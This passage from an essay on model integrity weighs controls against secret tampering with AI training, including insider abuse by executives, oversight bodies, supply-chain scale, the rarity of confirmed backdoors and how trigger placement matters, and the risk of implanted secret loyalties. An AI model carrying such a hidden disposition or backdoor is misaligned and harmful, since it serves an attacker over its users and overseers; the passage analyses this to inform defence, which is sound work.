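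A more troubling objection is that authorized changes may not be legitimate. Strict access control reduces the number of people who can corrupt a model, but it gives more power to those who still can. A chief executive who controls every approval could use the integrity system to stop honest engineers from undoing a harmful change.

Controls therefore have to restrict leaders as well as staff, and outsiders have to be able to check them. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. This check is useful, but it covers reports, not individual changes in training. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have employees use them to check each other's work. That wouldn't stop an executive from corrupting one model, but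 it would limit how much depends on that model.

Controls could also slow the safety research they are supposed to support, because alignment researchers alter rewards, train on bad data and build misaligned models, all of which look like tampering. There is too much code for any company to have two people read it all. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) examined 48 software projects that together form a typical AI system. With their dependencies, they came to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code.

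This is a good argument for limiting the strictest rules to what will go into a product. Some checks needn't cause delays. Apollo expects its audits to run alongside training, whereas tests of the finished model can hold up its release.

Nobody has confirmed a serious case of someone secretly giving a major commercial model a harmful disposition. Banerjee, who argues for more work on integrity, found no successful pretraining attack that had given a model a meaningful ideological bias. He is also unsure how much simple backdoors matter. A trigger that appears in many situations would probably come up during testing, while an obscure one affects few users unless the attacker can place it where it will do damage.

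Banerjee replies that successful sabotage often stays secret. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. But the possibility of secrecy isn't evidence that hidden cases exist. A better reason to act early is that a developer can't recreate missing records after an attack. This justifies measures that take little effort, such as signing datasets, even if the probability of tampering is low. Verifying every training step needs stronger justification.

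The threat could also grow as alignment research succeeds. Banerjee argues that secret loyalties become very dangerous if developers can reliably train a chosen disposition into a model and others can't easily prove that it is there. Alignment researchers are trying to make such training reliable so that they can give models good dispositions. The same methods would let an attacker instill a loyalty more precisely, so methods for detecting hidden dispositions and protecting the pipeline need to improve along with them.
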